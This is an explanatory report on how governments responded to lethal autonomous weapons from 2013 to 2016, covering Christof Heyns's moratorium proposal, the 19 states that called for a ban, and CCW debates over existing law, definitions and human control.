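# State positions on lethal autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2016

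## What were governments asked to do about autonomous weapons in 2013?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments first debated such weapons at the United Nations on 30 May 2013, in the Human Rights Council in Geneva. Over the next three and a half years, many took a public position for the first time. Some called for a ban, but most did not. On 16 December 2016, the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to set up a formal expert group.

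The debate began with two requests to governments. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states to suspend a list of activities, from testing autonomous weapons to using them, until they had agreed on rules. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a new coalition of non-governmental organizations, asked for a treaty banning the weapons outright.

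Heyns noted in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch were already using much the same definition of the weapons. He called them "lethal autonomous robotics" (LARs), and added that "autonomous" did not imply free will or moral agency. An autonomous machine can work in an open and changing setting, so its actions may be hard to predict, whereas an automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting.

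Military writers describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". A drone operator who picks the target and fires is "in the loop". A supervisor who watches the machine and can override it is "on the loop". With an autonomous weapon the human is "out of the loop", although people still program the machine's goals and decide when to switch it on. Heyns argued that a person who is formally on the loop can in practice be out of it, because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision.

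Heyns wrote that no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, though some weapons came close. The US Navy's Phalanx system automatically detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft that threaten a ship. Samsung Techwin's sentry robots in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas had human operators but also an "automatic mode". The boundary between autonomous and semi-automated weapons was uncertain. Heyns listed Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar emitters and destroys them, as an autonomous weapon system, but in 2010 his predecessor, Philip Alston, had placed it among the semi-automated weapons for which a human chooses the target and fires. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a later collection of the rapporteurs' texts, reprints Alston's report at length.

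### The law and the treaty forum

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Its rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the anticipated military advantage, and forbids the attack if the harm would be excessive.

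Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Where no specific rule exists, the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Heyns read the clause as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience. That is a strong reading, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself.

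States usually restrict a particular weapon by treaty, and one standing forum for this is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty whose restrictions are in five protocols, and its parties can add another. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a mandate or a new protocol, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief when Heyns reported, later wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the consensus rule clearly mattered to member states when the subject moved to the CCW.

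Protocol IV of 1995, which banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, offered a precedent for acting early. It applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because states could define a blinding laser by its purpose of causing permanent blindness, while engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of machine. Heyns observed that the same robotic platform can defuse a bomb or carry a weapon.

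### How the question reached the United Nations

Alston raised the subject first, in a report to the General Assembly in August 2010. He asked for "urgent consideration" of the legal, ethical and moral implications of robotic technology, and for a group of experts to examine it. He suggested that human rights specialists had paid the subject little attention because much of the information stayed inside military research establishments, few specialists had the technical background to follow it, and the topic sounded like science fiction.

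Two documents gave the issue more weight in late 2012. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, which called for a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. On 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. According to Human Rights Watch (2013), for up to ten years the directive generally allowed the department to develop or use fully autonomous systems only for nonlethal force, unless high-level officials waived the policy.

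Human Rights Watch called the directive in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, and Heyns called it "a form of moratorium" that might help win support for other moratoriums. Both descriptions were generous, because senior officials could waive the restriction, which made it partly an approval procedure. Human Rights Watch added that the policy was neither comprehensive nor permanent, and that the United States might find it hard to maintain if other countries began to deploy such weapons.

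The campaigners launched their coalition in London on 23 April 2013, with nine non-governmental organizations on its steering committee, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator. Other members included Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organization IKV Pax Christi, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the British group Article 36, named after the treaty provision. The coalition demanded a preemptive ban, through an international treaty and national laws, so that a human being would always make the decision to use lethal force against another.

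The model came from earlier campaigns. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada had worked for the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines, and a treaty against cluster munitions had followed in 2008. Governments concluded both treaties outside the CCW, after the weapons had killed and injured civilians for decades. The blinding laser protocol was the closer parallel for a weapon that nobody had yet deployed.

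### Heyns's argument for a pause

Heyns had dated his report 9 April, two weeks before the launch, and it became public at the end of the month. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) called it the first in-depth review of the issue under UN auspices. As a special rapporteur, Heyns was an independent expert whose recommendations did not bind states.

Heyns began by noting that people know little about a technology's risks before it exists, but once it exists, those with an interest in it may be strong enough to prevent controls. Governments able to build autonomous weapons said they did not envisage using them. Heyns found this only partly reassuring, because armed forces had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then dropped that restraint once arming them promised an advantage.

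#### The decision to go to war

Heyns counted people's reluctance to be killed, to lose those they love and to kill others among the things that keep states from using force. He argued that a state that could send machines would feel this reluctance less. Its public might lose interest, leaving the use of force as a largely financial or diplomatic question, and armed conflict might stop being a last resort. He also argued that robots would not always replace soldiers who would otherwise have to go, because where a public will not support a ground invasion, the alternative to sending machines may be to use no force at all.

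Heyns considered the objection that, by this reasoning, states should also avoid smart bombs, high-altitude airstrikes and anything else that lowers their own casualties. He answered that reducing a risk differs from removing it, and asked whether a conflict could still be called "war" when one side faced no danger and bore only economic costs. He added that fewer deaths in each conflict could still mean more deaths overall.

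Heyns acknowledged that drones and high-altitude airstrikes already raise the same problem, so this part of his case is more about the safety of the side that sends the weapons than about machines choosing targets. It is also a prediction, since nobody in 2013 could have had evidence of how often states with autonomous weapons would go to war.

#### Compliance with humanitarian law

Heyns was more guarded than the campaigners about whether the weapons could comply with the law, and he set out the opposing case in some detail. A robot feels no fear, takes no revenge, does not rape, and does not torture unless someone has programmed it to. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to survive, while a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. It can also leave a digital record for investigators. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had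 proposed an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep a military robot's actions lawful. Heyns allowed that states might have an obligation to use such machines if they could be made to comply better than soldiers.

He contrasted this with the kinds of judgment that the law requires. Distinction was difficult because sensors were inadequate, robots had trouble understanding context, and programmers would have to translate the legal definition of a civilian into code. A robot might not recognize that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender. Distinction was even harder in counter-insurgency, where fighters can often be identified only by interpreting their conduct.

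Proportionality raised a different difficulty because a target's value changes from moment to moment, and lawyers judge an attack by notions such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable military commander would do. Heyns left open whether anyone could ever write these notions into a program.

He concluded that the weapons would probably comply in some situations and fail in others. A system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. Because the weapons could be lawful in some settings, he had at least as much reason to ask governments for rules on where and how to use them as for a ban.

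#### Responsibility for unlawful deaths

Nobody can hold a robot responsible for an unlawful killing. Heyns considered whether programmers, manufacturers, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, their commanders or political leaders could be held responsible instead. A commander is responsible for the crimes of subordinates if he knew or should have known of them and failed to act, but he may not understand a robot's programming well enough for that test to be fair. If manufacturers were liable for damages, victims would have to sue, often in a foreign country and without money. So many people contribute to such a machine that perhaps no one person would understand how its parts interact.

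Heyns argued that if no one could suitably be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions, there would be a "responsibility vacuum" and states should regard the weapon as unlawful. He also suggested ways governments might close this gap. They could assign responsibility before each use, divide it among several people, install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal attack, or amend the rules on command responsibility.

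#### The "overriding consideration"

Heyns's last argument is that it might be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill even if they could comply with the law and, on average, saved lives. This argument covers enemy fighters, whom a soldier may lawfully attack, as well as civilians, the main concern of the earlier arguments about the law. Heyns called it "an overriding consideration": if delegating the decision is unacceptable in principle, no degree of technical competence can justify it.

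Heyns reasoned that a human being should make each decision to use lethal force and bear the moral cost of the life lost, and that a machine cannot do this because it has neither morality nor mortality. Human soldiers are capable of atrocities, but they sometimes show mercy where the law does not require it. Heyns feared that machines built only to meet the legal minimum would remove that possibility. He also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to kill.

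If autonomous weapons would save lives, any objection to them has to outweigh those lives. In 2013 Heyns had not settled whether one did. In May 2014 he told CCW delegates that the right to life and the right to dignity might conflict, and that he could not see "a quick and easy answer". By April 2015 he had decided, and told the next meeting that if fully autonomous weapons could save lives, that was "a benefit we have to do without", because letting machines outside human control kill some people to save others was using the first group as a means.

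His 2013 conclusions show the earlier uncertainty, because they left room for exceptions that a firm objection in principle would rule out. Those who wanted to deploy the weapons would bear the burden of proving that specific uses should be permitted in particular circumstances.

### What Heyns recommended

Heyns's main recommendation, in paragraph 113, was that the Human Rights Council urge every state to declare its own moratorium and put it into effect. Each state would stop, at least, testing, producing, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using the weapons. The moratoria would last until there was an internationally agreed framework on the weapons' future. He also made this request directly to states.

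In paragraph 114 he proposed that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights convene a high-level panel "as a matter of priority", with experts from fields such as law, robotics, military operations, diplomacy and ethics. The panel would publish its report within a year. Its tasks would include reviewing the technology, assessing whether existing law was adequate and proposing the framework needed before the moratoria could end.

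Heyns also made less demanding requests. He asked governments to commit to following humanitarian and human rights law at every stage of development, take part in international debate, and be as open as possible about how they review new weapons. Article 36 reviews are internal and rely on good faith, and nobody can oblige a state to disclose the outcome, so he asked governments at least to explain their procedures.

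The seven activities do not include research and development, and the omission looks deliberate. Elsewhere in the report, Heyns listed research and development separately from testing among the activities that disarmament treaties typically restrict. He also noted that the importance of free scientific study discourages regulation at that stage. A state could still go further, because the list was preceded by the words "at least".

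Accounts from the time were unclear about whether the proposed moratorium covered development. Heyns's own press release of 30 May, reproduced in full in Wittes's *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2013), called for a global pause in "development and deployment", but its list of activities to suspend left out both development and testing. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) described a moratorium on development, and Heyns used the same wording when he looked back in September 2016. Under paragraph 113 as written, a state could have continued designing an autonomous weapon and writing its software, but it could not have tested the result, which would have kept most such projects from getting very far.

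The moratorium also differed from a ban in that each government would have declared its own, without a treaty, and only until the framework existed. Heyns explained in 2015 that he had chosen a moratorium to give the debate time to develop, and to let delegates and himself "make up our minds". The Campaign supported it as a first step toward the treaty it wanted. That framework still does not exist, so a government that had adopted the moratorium in 2013 on Heyns's terms would still be observing it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favor of moving to negotiations, with no treaty yet agreed.

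In April 2015 Heyns himself told CCW delegates that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. In February 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, issued a *Joint report* on the management of public assemblies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN rapporteurs call for ban* quotes the recommendation: "Autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited." That report concerned policing, but in April 2016 Heyns again told CCW delegates that the ban should cover armed conflict too. The ban went further than the pause he had requested earlier, but it covered a narrower class of weapons, since weapons under meaningful human control would stay lawful.

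The High Commissioner does not appear to have convened the panel, and Heyns did not renew the proposal in his next annual report, of April 2014. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), his only recommendation there on autonomous weapons was that the Council "remain seized" of the issue and engage with the disarmament bodies' work. The CCW's parties had already agreed in November 2013 to discuss the issue themselves. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Council that the subject belonged only in disarmament forums, as the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) recorded. Brazil and Pakistan agreed with Heyns that the Council should stay involved. Heyns's concern was partly practical, because police forces might also come to use autonomous weapons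 and the CCW has no mandate over law enforcement.

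## Which states called for a ban, and on what grounds?

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Of the delegations that responded, only Pakistan asked for a ban. Its delegate, Mariam Aftab, saw a need "to move beyond national moratoria" and said governments should consider banning the use of the weapons, as they had banned blinding lasers. She argued that such a technology is almost impossible to restrict once it is in operation, as drones had shown.

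Cuba and Sierra Leone supported Heyns's moratorium, according to Mary Wareham's transcript of the UN's video in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Cuba's delegate added the endorsement at the podium, since the written statement had not mentioned a moratorium. Sierra Leone repeated Heyns's recommendation almost word for word and also backed his proposed panel of experts. The transcript is a better source than UN Geneva's (2013) summary of the meeting, which omits both endorsements.

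Some of the objections were to American drones, which have human operators. Cuba asked for figures on the people drones had killed, and Iran described US strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan as a current use of lethal autonomous robotics. The United States had already said that human operators controlled the weapons on its unmanned aircraft at all times. The strikes help explain why Pakistan spoke first and most strongly. The International Association of Democratic Lawyers told the Council that the strikes had killed about 3,000 people in Pakistan.

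Brazil and Switzerland objected to machines deciding to kill, but neither asked for a ban or a moratorium. Brazil said that law, morality and religion had always struggled with people killing one another, and that robots with power over life and death would raise many further concerns. Switzerland said that states may not delegate their responsibility for using lethal force under any circumstances. Both supported a panel of experts.

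The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and had "no plans to call for or to support an international ban". Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both reported that it was the only state to reject a moratorium as well. The British delegate mentions only a ban in the transcript, but a government that considers existing law sufficient has little reason to accept a moratorium.

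Counts of the speakers differ. The Campaign named 20 states, Article 36 counted 24, and UNA-UK's *UN report calls for moratorium on development of Killer Robots* gave 26 without naming them. Wareham's list of speakers probably explains the gap between the first two. It has 24 entries, excluding the UN disarmament office. Removing the European Union, Iraq, Uganda and a second statement that Pakistan gave for the Organization of the Islamic Conference leaves the Campaign's 20 states. In UN Geneva's summary, Iraq defended its use of the death penalty and Uganda discussed displaced people, and neither mentioned robots. Even 20 is slightly too high, because Sweden spoke only about the rapporteur's mandate and his coming report on drones.

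### The 19 states

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots kept a dated list of the states that had called for a ban. Its *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) lists 19 states, all of which made the call before the end of 2016.

| Occasion | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council, May 2013 | Pakistan (30 May) | 1 |
| CCW expert meeting, May 2014 | Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See (13 May); Cuba (16 May) | 5 |
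| CCW expert meeting, April 2015 | Ghana (16 April); Bolivia (17 April) | 7 |
| CCW annual meeting, November 2015 | Zimbabwe (12 November); State of Palestine (13 November) | 9 |
| CCW expert meeting, April 2016 | Algeria, Costa Rica (11 April); Mexico (13 April); Chile, Nicaragua (14 April) | 14 |
| CCW Review Conference, December 2016 | Argentina, Panama, Peru (12 December); Guatemala, Venezuela (13 December) | 19 |

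The speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) confirm that the last five states spoke on the dates the Campaign gives, but they don't confirm what the states said.

Twelve of the 19 states calling for a ban are Latin American or Caribbean, and four are African. The others are Pakistan and two UN observers, the State of Palestine and the Holy See. None is a permanent member of the Security Council, and none belongs to NATO or the European Union. The 19 also include none of the six countries that Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) later named as investing heavily in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

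Most of the 19 were therefore more likely to face these weapons than to build them, and some said so. Ghana remarked in April 2015 that the weapons' proponents evidently expected other people to be the victims. Pakistan argued in 2013 that developing countries would suffer disproportionately, because they had borne the brunt of wars since the Cold War. Its written text also referred to developing countries that might not have access to the technology, but Aftab left those words out. They could have suggested that Pakistan's main objection was to not having the weapons.

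The group was also a small minority within the CCW. Egypt had signed the convention but not ratified it, while Ghana and Zimbabwe had not joined and attended the December 2016 conference as non-parties. That left 16 supporters among the 123 parties that Wareham (2016) counted that spring in *Report on Activities*. Under the consensus rule, even a large majority could not have imposed a ban.

### The case they made in May 2014

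Four states called for a ban on 13 May 2014, the opening day of the first CCW expert meeting, and Cuba joined them on the last day. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) summarizes their statements.

Pakistan made the broadest case. It said that autonomous weapons lacked morality and intuition, that nobody could program them to comply with humanitarian law, and that they would create an "accountability vacuum". It also argued that they would make states readier to go to war and lead to "one-sided killing" and an unchecked arms race. Pakistan asked for a new CCW protocol to ban them in advance.

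Much of Pakistan's statement, including the points about accountability and one-sided killing, closely follows Heyns's report. Pakistan also called the weapons the next military revolution after gunpowder and nuclear weapons, a comparison that Brazil had credited to Heyns a year earlier. Pakistan's statement is therefore not independent support for these arguments, though the borrowing does not weaken them.

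Pakistan itself spoke mostly about security. Later in the meeting it warned that states might respond to autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. It also disputed several legal experts' view that existing law could handle autonomous weapons like any others, arguing that this was a "killing machine" and not an ordinary weapon in human hands. In October 2014 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, told a General Assembly committee that introducing the weapons would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable", as Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014) reported.

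Ecuador spoke first in the general debate. It said that letting a weapon make fundamental decisions about life and death was unacceptable, and asked who would be responsible for war crimes. Egypt's argument was mainly about timing. It said that no treaty body governed the weapons, and that experience showed it was better to ban a weapon before it existed than afterwards. It proposed a moratorium while states discussed the subject, leading to a prohibition.

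The Holy See made the most philosophical case. Its representative, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, said that no one could program a machine to truly replace human control over life and death. Vatican Radio's *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems* (2014) quotes his reason, that such weapons "can never replace the human capacity for moral reasoning", even in war. He added that even weapons that complied with the law could dehumanize warfare and make war too easy to start.

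Cuba went from calling for a moratorium to calling for a ban within a year. In 2013 it argued that people who can kill without physical risk may use force where none is needed, and that any place could become part of "a large and perpetual battlefield". It later said that giving a machine the capacity to make life-and-death decisions was completely unethical.

### What they wanted to prohibit

The 19 states all called for a ban but differed on what it should cover. In its 2013 statement, Pakistan referred to a ban on use. Ecuador wanted a protocol against design and use, while Egypt's proposal, according to Human Rights Watch, also covered research and development.

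In April 2016 Algeria called for a binding treaty to prohibit acquiring, designing, developing, testing, deploying, transferring and using the weapons, one of the fullest lists any state gave. In 2013 it had only asked Heyns what measures he would advise in addition to his moratorium. Algeria's list adds design and development to the activities covered by that moratorium but leaves out production and assembly. This omission probably matters little, because a state that may not design, test or acquire a weapon has nothing to manufacture.

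In December 2016, Argentina called for a preemptive ban on the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The next day, Venezuela called for a ban that also covered trade. Mexico added that negotiations could take place outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which would have freed them from its consensus rule.

States also described the weapons differently. In April 2015, Tomasi said it would be wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control (Vatican Radio, 2015). That description might exclude a weapon that selected its own targets under effective human control, but a ban on every weapon that met Heyns's definition would include it. The choice between the two would have decided whether a treaty affected existing air defenses. The United States had pointed out in 2013 that its Patriot and Aegis systems, which can operate autonomously under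 human supervision, met Heyns's definition.

### Would the arguments apply to a weapon that obeyed the law?

Several of these arguments depend on the assumption that autonomous weapons will break humanitarian law. They would fail if engineers could build one that never did.

Pakistan claimed that nobody can program a weapon to comply with the law of war, and Nicaragua said in November 2015 that the weapons could not guarantee distinction or proportionality. Both claims depend entirely on what the technology can do. At the May 2014 meeting, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from fighters. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, thought it reasonable to assume that computers would one day manage it. If he was right, the two states' argument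 justifies a pause better than a permanent ban. Ronald Arkin took roughly that position, calling a ban premature but supporting a moratorium. Supporters of a ban could still reply that compliance would be hard to prove. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, asked how anyone could adequately test a weapon without being able to predict its likely effects.

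The accountability objection also depends partly on the technology, because a weapon that never killed unlawfully would leave no unlawful death for anyone to answer for. Real weapons fail, so the objection remains in practice. Lawyers disagreed about how serious it was. Thilo Marauhn, of the University of Giessen, told the 2014 meeting that responsibility arises when someone launches the attack, and that neither the programmer nor the commander would escape it. Sharkey's committee answered that the person who launches an autonomous weapon has not made the final decision, because the machine still has choices to make. If Marauhn was right, or if states adopted clearer rules on responsibility, a ban would not be needed to meet this objection.

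The warnings about easier wars and an arms race would apply even if autonomous weapons complied perfectly with humanitarian law. That law governs how states fight but does not stop them from starting a war, and a precise, lawful weapon that puts no soldiers at risk might be especially tempting to use. But as Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy pointed out, the argument applies to other means of warfare too. Cuba and Pakistan also objected to drones, so they could accept this implication more easily than most governments.

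Only one of the two forms of the moral objection would also rule out a weapon that made no mistakes. When Tomasi said that no machine can replace human moral reasoning, he could have meant that machines will always reason worse than people, a prediction that might prove false. He could also have meant that a person must make the decision however well a machine might make it. Ecuador and Cuba made much the same claim as this second one when they called it unacceptable to give a weapon such decisions, as did Bolivia when it said that the right to life "should not be delegated to a machine".

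A government that objects to autonomous weapons on principle has to be willing to ban them even if they would save civilian lives, as Heyns was by 2015. The United States raised this issue at the 2014 meeting, asking how it would change the ethical calculation if autonomous weapons reduced civilian casualties. The objection on principle is still the strongest ground for a permanent ban, because it applies only to autonomous weapons and does not depend on how well they work.

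### How the Campaign counted

The Campaign decided which statements counted as a call for a ban, and it applied no obvious standard. It dated Pakistan's support from May 2013, when Aftab said that governments "should consider a ban on the use" of the weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* quoted her as asking for "a complete ban", which is stronger than the transcript. Zambia's statement in April 2016 that a ban must be "on the table" was about as firm as Pakistan's in the 2013 transcript, but the Campaign did not list Zambia. Pakistan clearly called for a ban in May 2014, so counting its 2013 statement affects the date of its entry but not the total of 19.

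Austria's 2014 call for a freeze and Sierra Leone's support for a moratorium did not count as calls for a ban either. Egypt also asked for a moratorium, but it qualified because it named prohibition as the goal. These decisions are defensible for an organization that wanted a treaty, but they leave out governments that favored a real restriction.

Most entries rest on a short statement, and the list doesn't show how much effort each government put into the cause. Bolivia's call in April 2015 was still its only comment on the subject five years later, according to Human Rights Watch, and Zimbabwe attended none of the CCW's expert meetings on autonomous weapons. By contrast, Wareham recorded that the five supporters from 2014 (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) pressed for a ban throughout the April 2016 meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots*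 (2016) had listed nine states the month before, so the total rose by more than half in a week. It rose again in December, to 19, which was fewer than a quarter of the 81 states that had by then given their views in a multilateral forum.

The list of states calling for a ban had grown to 30 by March 2020, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020). The additions included Brazil, Austria and China, which called for a ban on use only. In 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favored negotiations, but this is a looser measure because a treaty could regulate some autonomous weapons without banning them all.

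## Why did most governments not support a ban?

Few governments that did not call for a ban defended autonomous weapons. At the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, no government said openly that it was developing them, and only the Czech Republic and Israel described them as desirable, according to Wareham. Governments disagreed mostly about whether existing law was enough, whether they needed a definition first, and what human control of a weapon means.

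### Was existing law enough?

The United Kingdom, Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. In May 2014 the United Kingdom said that if autonomous weapons could not comply with that law, their unrestricted use would already be unlawful. It could imagine lawful uses, for example where no civilians were present, though these would require a high level of human oversight. On this reasoning, the only effect of a ban would be to forbid lawful uses needlessly. Sweden read the same law more strictly, saying that it effectively ruled out autonomous weapons for the time being, though better technology might change that.

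Critics answered that states had written the rules with people in mind. Norway said in April 2016 that many core rules presume human judgment, and Brazil questioned whether Additional Protocol I, which seems to concern human actions, was relevant to machines. Belarus had argued in 2014 that if general rules were enough, states might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva for negotiating arms treaties. The ban on blinding lasers supports Belarus's argument, since states adopted it even though the general rules already applied to those weapons. It shows that a specific ban can be worth having, but governments still had to decide whether autonomous weapons needed one.

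The governments that relied on existing law also relied on Article 36 reviews of new weapons. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the US delegate, Meier (2014), suggested that states agree on best practices for such reviews by 2016. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) asked for a legally non-binding document and said it would not endorse developing the weapons.

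Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) reported that, of the states that discussed weapons reviews in April 2016, only China and India doubted their value. China called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" and pointed to their failures. India noted that not every state conducts them, and asked those that do how many times they had rejected a weapon.

The ICRC considered weapons reviews necessary but insufficient. One of its lawyers, Gilles Giacca, told the April meeting that where and when a force deploys a weapon is decisive. A reviewer might approve a weapon for use against warships on the open sea, but that would not stop a commander from later sending it into a busy port. A state need assess only the normal use it expects at the time of the review, not every possible misuse, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016),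 an essay by a participant critical of the case for a ban. Pakistan objected more broadly in 2014 that each state reviews its own weapons alone, while the problem called for a multilateral solution.

#### Possible benefits

The United States, Israel and, in 2014, the Czech Republic also argued that autonomous weapons could have benefits. The United States said that autonomy already made some weapons more accurate, and that a future weapon might deactivate itself at the last moment if circumstances changed, even after its operators had lost contact with it. Israel expected the weapons to be more predictable than soldiers because they have no emotions. It also suggested that commanders could make compliance easier by limiting a weapon to a certain territory, task or type of target, and that engineers could help by programming it to wait for a person's instructions when the situation was unclear.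 The Czech Republic assumed that armed forces would deploy the weapons, because they would be efficient, fail less often and reduce military losses.

Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, asked the 2014 meeting when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She was challenging the motives of the weapons' makers, but a weapon could spare civilians whatever its makers intended. More practically, the ICRC asked in *Autonomous weapons* (2014) whether armed forces could do the same tasks while people kept direct control, for instance by operating the weapon remotely. If they could, greater precision would not be a reason for letting the weapon choose its own targets.

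Remote control is least useful when communications fail or an attack comes too fast for a person to respond. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, said these were the two main reasons for militaries to take a person out of the loop. The case for autonomy is therefore stronger in those situations than as a general claim that autonomous weapons spare civilians.

Neither side could prove its predictions about weapons that did not yet exist, so much depended on which side had the burden of proof. The United States asked in 2014 where that burden lay in declaring a weapon unlawful. Heyns had placed it on those who wanted to deploy autonomous weapons. In April 2016, France, Italy and Switzerland all called a ban premature, which in practice left the burden on those who wanted a ban.

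### Did a definition have to come first?

Russia and China repeatedly pointed out that states had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. In April 2016 China said that "first, we must know what autonomy means", and Russia considered more formal talks premature because states had no common understanding of the subject. Canada replied that debating the meaning of autonomy out of context was not useful. The United States also thought that states could continue without a definition, though it wanted a clearer idea of the scope. The United Kingdom used the lack of a definition to argue specifically against a ban, saying that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define".

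Campaigners suspected that the demand for a definition was a way of blocking progress, and China and Russia gave them some reason to think so. Wareham recorded that both declined to offer a definition of their own in April 2016, when ten other states gave detailed statements on theirs. Russia had also warned in 2014 against trying to write legal definitions so early. India also declined to offer a definition, but on the grounds that the proposed ones were "self-serving", intended either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them.

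Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian legal expert, told the meeting that negotiators usually settle the definition at the end of treaty talks, and that some treaties never define their weapons exhaustively. Brazil pointed out that this case was different because lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so delegates could not rely on shared experience of them. The same had been true of blinding lasers, though their purpose made them easier to identify. The delegates eventually accepted that a final definition was impossible at that stage but that a provisional one would help.

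#### One weapon under two definitions

The ICRC's broad definition covered any weapon that can independently select and attack targets. The ICRC said that some such weapons were already in use, mostly for narrow tasks and in restricted settings.

France's definition was much narrower. The weapon had to be mobile, able to adapt to its surroundings on land, at sea or in the air, and able to select a target and fire lethal munitions without any human intervention or validation. It would also have no communication or control link with the chain of command. Because it could teach itself as its environment changed, its behavior would be somewhat unpredictable. France excluded remotely operated, supervised and automatic weapons.

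Whether Israel's Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Its operators launch it toward an area where they expect enemy radars. It searches for radar signals, flies into the source and explodes. Nobody picks the individual radar, so the Harpy appears to meet the ICRC's definition. It also meets France's requirements that an autonomous weapon be mobile and need no one to validate its attacks. But it follows a fixed program and does not learn, so France would probably have called it automatic, even if its operators could not contact it in flight.

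Other definitions also differed on whether they would cover the Harpy. Switzerland's proposal would include it, because it covered weapons that partly or fully replace a person in using force against people or property. Japan described force against a human target, which might exclude a weapon aimed at radars. The United Kingdom described a machine that understands what a commander intends and why, then decides for itself how to achieve it. No such machine existed in 2016, and this definition would exclude the Harpy, which is far simpler.

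A ban based on the broad definition would therefore have affected weapons already in service, perhaps including Patriot and Aegis. The United States and the United Kingdom insisted that existing weapons were outside the discussion. States could have written exceptions into a treaty. In 2014 the Czech Republic said it could accept a ban on search-and-destroy operations with no human in the loop, but not one on aircraft defense. Such a rule would probably have prohibited the Harpy and allowed most air defenses.

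A ban based on the French definition would not have required armed forces to give up any weapons they had at the time. France and the United Kingdom doubted that anyone would build a fully autonomous weapon, because commanders need to know what their forces are doing. In April 2016, Egypt asked why it was difficult to ban the weapons in advance if everyone agreed that they did not yet exist. France answered in part that autonomous systems might in some circumstances respect the law better than people. This answer is hard to reconcile with France's view that such weapons would be "militarily useless".

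The ICRC thought autonomous weapons would probably arrive as gradual improvements to existing systems, and it worried that a narrow definition would not account for this. An autonomous version of a piloted drone might differ only in its software, which an outside observer could not see. Some governments worried instead that a broad ban would restrict civilian work. South Korea did not want the talks to limit robots for peaceful purposes, and the Czech Republic thought it would be difficult to prohibit research so close to civilian robotics.

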